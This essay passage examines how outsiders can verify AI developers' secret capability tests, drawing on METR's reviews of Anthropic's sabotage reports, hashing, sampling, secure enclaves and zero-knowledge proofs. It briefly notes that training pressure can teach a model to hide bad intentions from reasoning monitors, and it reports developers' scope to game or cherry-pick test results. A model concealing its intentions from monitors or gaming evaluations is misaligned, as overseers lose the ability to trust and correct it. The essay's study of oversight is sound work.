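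METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what else the reviewers saw: a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. The reviewers also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that their judgement depended on, including that Anthropic knew of no reason to think the test results were particularly misleading.

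METR described the redactions in general terms without revealing the withheld material. It said that they were relatively small, that Anthropic had marked each one in the public text, and that they concerned training methods, how training data was filtered, differences between models and the state of internal research. It agreed that the withheld material fell under Anthropic's two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial information, and thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance.

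It also told readers that only two of the cuts affected METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material, and the final report disclosed that METR had received the estimate and gave some details of how the two Opus models differ. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing and that an outsider who saw it still agreed with the conclusion.

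METR could vouch that Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the estimate and that the estimate supported the argument, but it could not directly verify that the estimate was right.

METR's questions were as useful as the documents. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's first answer, like MI5's account of the Manchester intelligence, could have been sincere but wrong.

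METR also wanted to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check on a large company, especially if few employees know about any one part of the work.

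The public cannot read Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, though METR reports that the company changed nothing. METR's review did criticize the report. An earlier draft raised 23 issues, six of them significant, and the published version still raised 12, three of them significant.

METR has since repeated the exercise, reviewing an unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, when it later assessed a section on automated research, it also drew on evidence from its previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that the public could not read. Because a developer may publish a different draft from the one a reviewer approved, METR (2026) promised to publish another review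 if changes in Anthropic's updated text materially affected METR's opinions.

Other arrangements give readers less information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot covering several companies, any of which could withdraw without the public learning of it. Companies could also redact their own information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions.

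A reviewer hired by the invented developer on the terms of the 2025 review could tell the public that the two cuts do not affect the score or the pass mark. She could also read the 200 questions and say whether she thought they were good. She would find it harder to tell whether the developer had changed the questions or the scoring after a first attempt went badly.

### Publishing a digest before the test

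Publishing the pass mark in advance lets the developer prove that it did not change the mark later. It cannot publish the questions in advance, but it can publish a digital fingerprint of them (a cryptographic hash).

A hash function turns any text into a short code called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 always produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its digest.

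The developer could use one as follows:

1. It writes out the protocol, including the questions, the scoring rules, the settings, the pass mark and the version of the model.
2. It adds a long random value. Otherwise, someone who knew most of the protocol could guess the rest, compute the digest of each guess and see which one matched.
3. It computes the SHA-256 digest of the combined text and publishes it somewhere that it cannot edit later, such as a newspaper.
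4. It runs the test and announces the result.
5. It gives the protocol and the random value to a reviewer, or eventually to the public. Anyone who has both can compute the digest again and compare it with the published one.

If the digests match, the text has not changed since the developer published the first digest. To cheat, the developer would need two different protocols with the same digest. The known general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take roughly ten trillion years on a machine that made a billion billion attempts a second.

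If the developer hashes the whole protocol as one text, nobody can check the hash without reading everything, including the questions. The developer can avoid this by hashing each part separately with its own random value. It could then reveal the scoring rules to everyone and the questions only to a reviewer.

A digest does not show that a test is any good or that the developer ever ran it. Nor does it show that the developer published the digest before testing began, since the developer could have run the test, disliked the result and changed the scoring first.

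The developer might write three protocols with different scoring rules, publish their digests in three places, and later reveal only the protocol under which the model scored below 60%. To prevent this, the developer could announce in advance that it will publish one digest per model on one public register, and that no other digest counts. An outside body could stop the developer from running the test early by withholding its questions until the digest of the scoring rules and settings is public.

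Computing a digest takes very little computation, so it is worth doing alongside other checks despite these limits. A digest would also help when drafts change, because METR could print the digest of the version it had reviewed and anyone could then check whether Anthropic had published the same text.

### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose the developer draws its 200 questions from a pool of several thousand. An expert may need an hour or more to check a difficult question, so a reviewer is unlikely to check them all. She can instead inspect a random sample. If a share f of the pool is faulty and she checks n questions, the chance that she finds at least one faulty question is

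1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of questions that are faulty | 20 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |

A sample of 20 questions will almost certainly expose the problem if 20% of the pool is faulty, but will miss it more than a third of the time if only 5% is. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that deserves 62% will score only about 59%, and the developer will release it without safeguards.

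The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every faulty question she sees. If she recognises 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 20 drops from 64% to 51%. A biologist who has done the experiments will therefore learn more from the same sample than a general auditor.

The developer must not know in advance which questions the reviewer will check, or it could fix only those. It can number the questions, publish a cryptographic digest of each one, and then let the reviewer pick 20 numbers. If the public suspects the two are colluding, a lottery draw held after publication could pick the numbers instead. The developer then has to hand over the questions with those numbers, and they must match the published digests.

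The reviewer can check the marking in the same way, by drawing 20 of the model's answers and scoring them herself. But a sample can only reveal faults in what the developer put into the pool. If the developer left out the most dangerous subjects, the test would miss them even if every question were accurate.

Publishing the questions after the developer stops using them would let the public inspect them too. By then, it no longer matters whether future models memorise them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that a company might disclose a model's weaknesses more widely once it has fixed them or after a set time, such as 12 months.

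Some questions, however, remain unsafe to publish even after a test is retired. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, but the answers could remain useful to an attacker long afterward. A developer could publish only its harmless retired questions and leave the others to a reviewer, but readers would then see an unrepresentative sample.

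Late checks help only if someone corrects the record. SecureBio promises in its published principles to issue errata if it finds errors in a report or changes its opinion. The hypothetical developer would also have to say what it will do if a retired question turns out to be wrong and the corrected score is above 60%, since the model may have been on sale for a year by then.

### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

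Some computer chips can help show that the developer ran the test, which a digest cannot do. These chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter them. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which program it ran.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets an auditor test a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the questions. The developer sends its encrypted model to a secure enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the result to digests of the model, the questions and the program.

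The same system can later show a customer that the model answering them is the one that was tested. In the invented case, this would let customers detect whether the developer had tested one version and sold them another.

The researchers tried their system on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, which ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that usually run AI models. The table compares the compressed model in the enclave with the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. A token is a word or part of a word.

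| | Enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much. But if each of the invented test's 200 questions needed 1,000 tokens, the whole test would cost less than $12 and take about 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. Neither the cost nor the time is a serious obstacle for a model of this size.

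The lower score is more worrying. Some of the gap may come from answers that the scoring program could not read, but a developer's compressed model might still score below 60% when the full model would have scored above it. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that use graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. In 2025, however, these enclaves could not combine several chips, and the largest models need many.

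The public must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which was Amazon in this experiment. Researchers have found ways to attack such enclaves. Running the test on several companies' hardware would make a false result less likely, but the model or the questions could leak if any one enclave failed.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove mathematically that they performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it, which removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a digest of its model, then runs the test and produces a proof that the model with that digest gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

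*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on a range of real models, using a type of proof that is short and quick to check. The method hides the model but assumes the test questions are public, so the invented developer could not use it unchanged.

Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a question, 200 questions would take 50 hours. The most capable models are probably much larger, and a model that reasons at length before answering would need longer proofs. Research continues, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists many such systems, including one for a 2026 conference that proves how a language model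 was fine-tuned.

With both technologies, the developer chooses what to prove, which may not be what the public wants to know. The developer can set the model to its lowest reasoning effort and obtain a valid proof of a misleadingly low score. It could also run the test ten times and publish only the lowest result, unless the rules require it to record every run.

### What each method leaves to trust

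In the table, "done" covers both the test and the rule about safeguards, and "done well" covers both the quality of the test and the strength of the safeguards.

| Method | Was it done? | Was it done well? | Did it work? | Whom the public must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing everything except the questions | Only on the developer's word | Partly, since readers can judge the method but not the questions | No | The developer |
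| A reviewer who reads the redacted parts | Yes, if the reviewer checks the original records | Yes, as far as the reviewer's expertise goes | Seldom | The reviewer, and the developer for anything the reviewer cannot verify |
| A digest published in advance | No, it shows only that the text did not change | No | No | Whoever keeps the register, and the developer for everything except the text |
| Random inspection | Partly, if the sample includes the model's answers | Yes for the questions in the pool, no for missing subjects | No | The inspector |
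| Secure hardware | Yes for the test, no for the safeguards | No | No | The hardware company, and whoever chose the questions and settings |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes for the test, no for the safeguards | No | No | Whoever chose the questions and settings |

The methods that rely least on trust cannot establish the most important point, that a test measures the ability to make a weapon. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should explain why their measurements are valid. This explanation has to be written in plain prose and judged by an expert. Anthropic gave part of one when it wrote that its DNA test may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus. A signed record from an enclave would have certified the score without revealing this problem.

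Outsiders can check the safeguards more easily, because they can try them on the released product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a decision much like the invented promise. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and released them with safeguards that it considered sufficient. SecureBio tested the safeguards on the most powerful of the three after OpenAI had given a limited group of organisations access. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model answered 99% of the harmless biology prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

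Readers learned that about a third of the dangerous prompts got through the filters, and SecureBio did not have to print any of the prompts. But OpenAI may have strengthened the filters before the wider release, and a refusal rate does not measure how many people with bad intentions got useful help.
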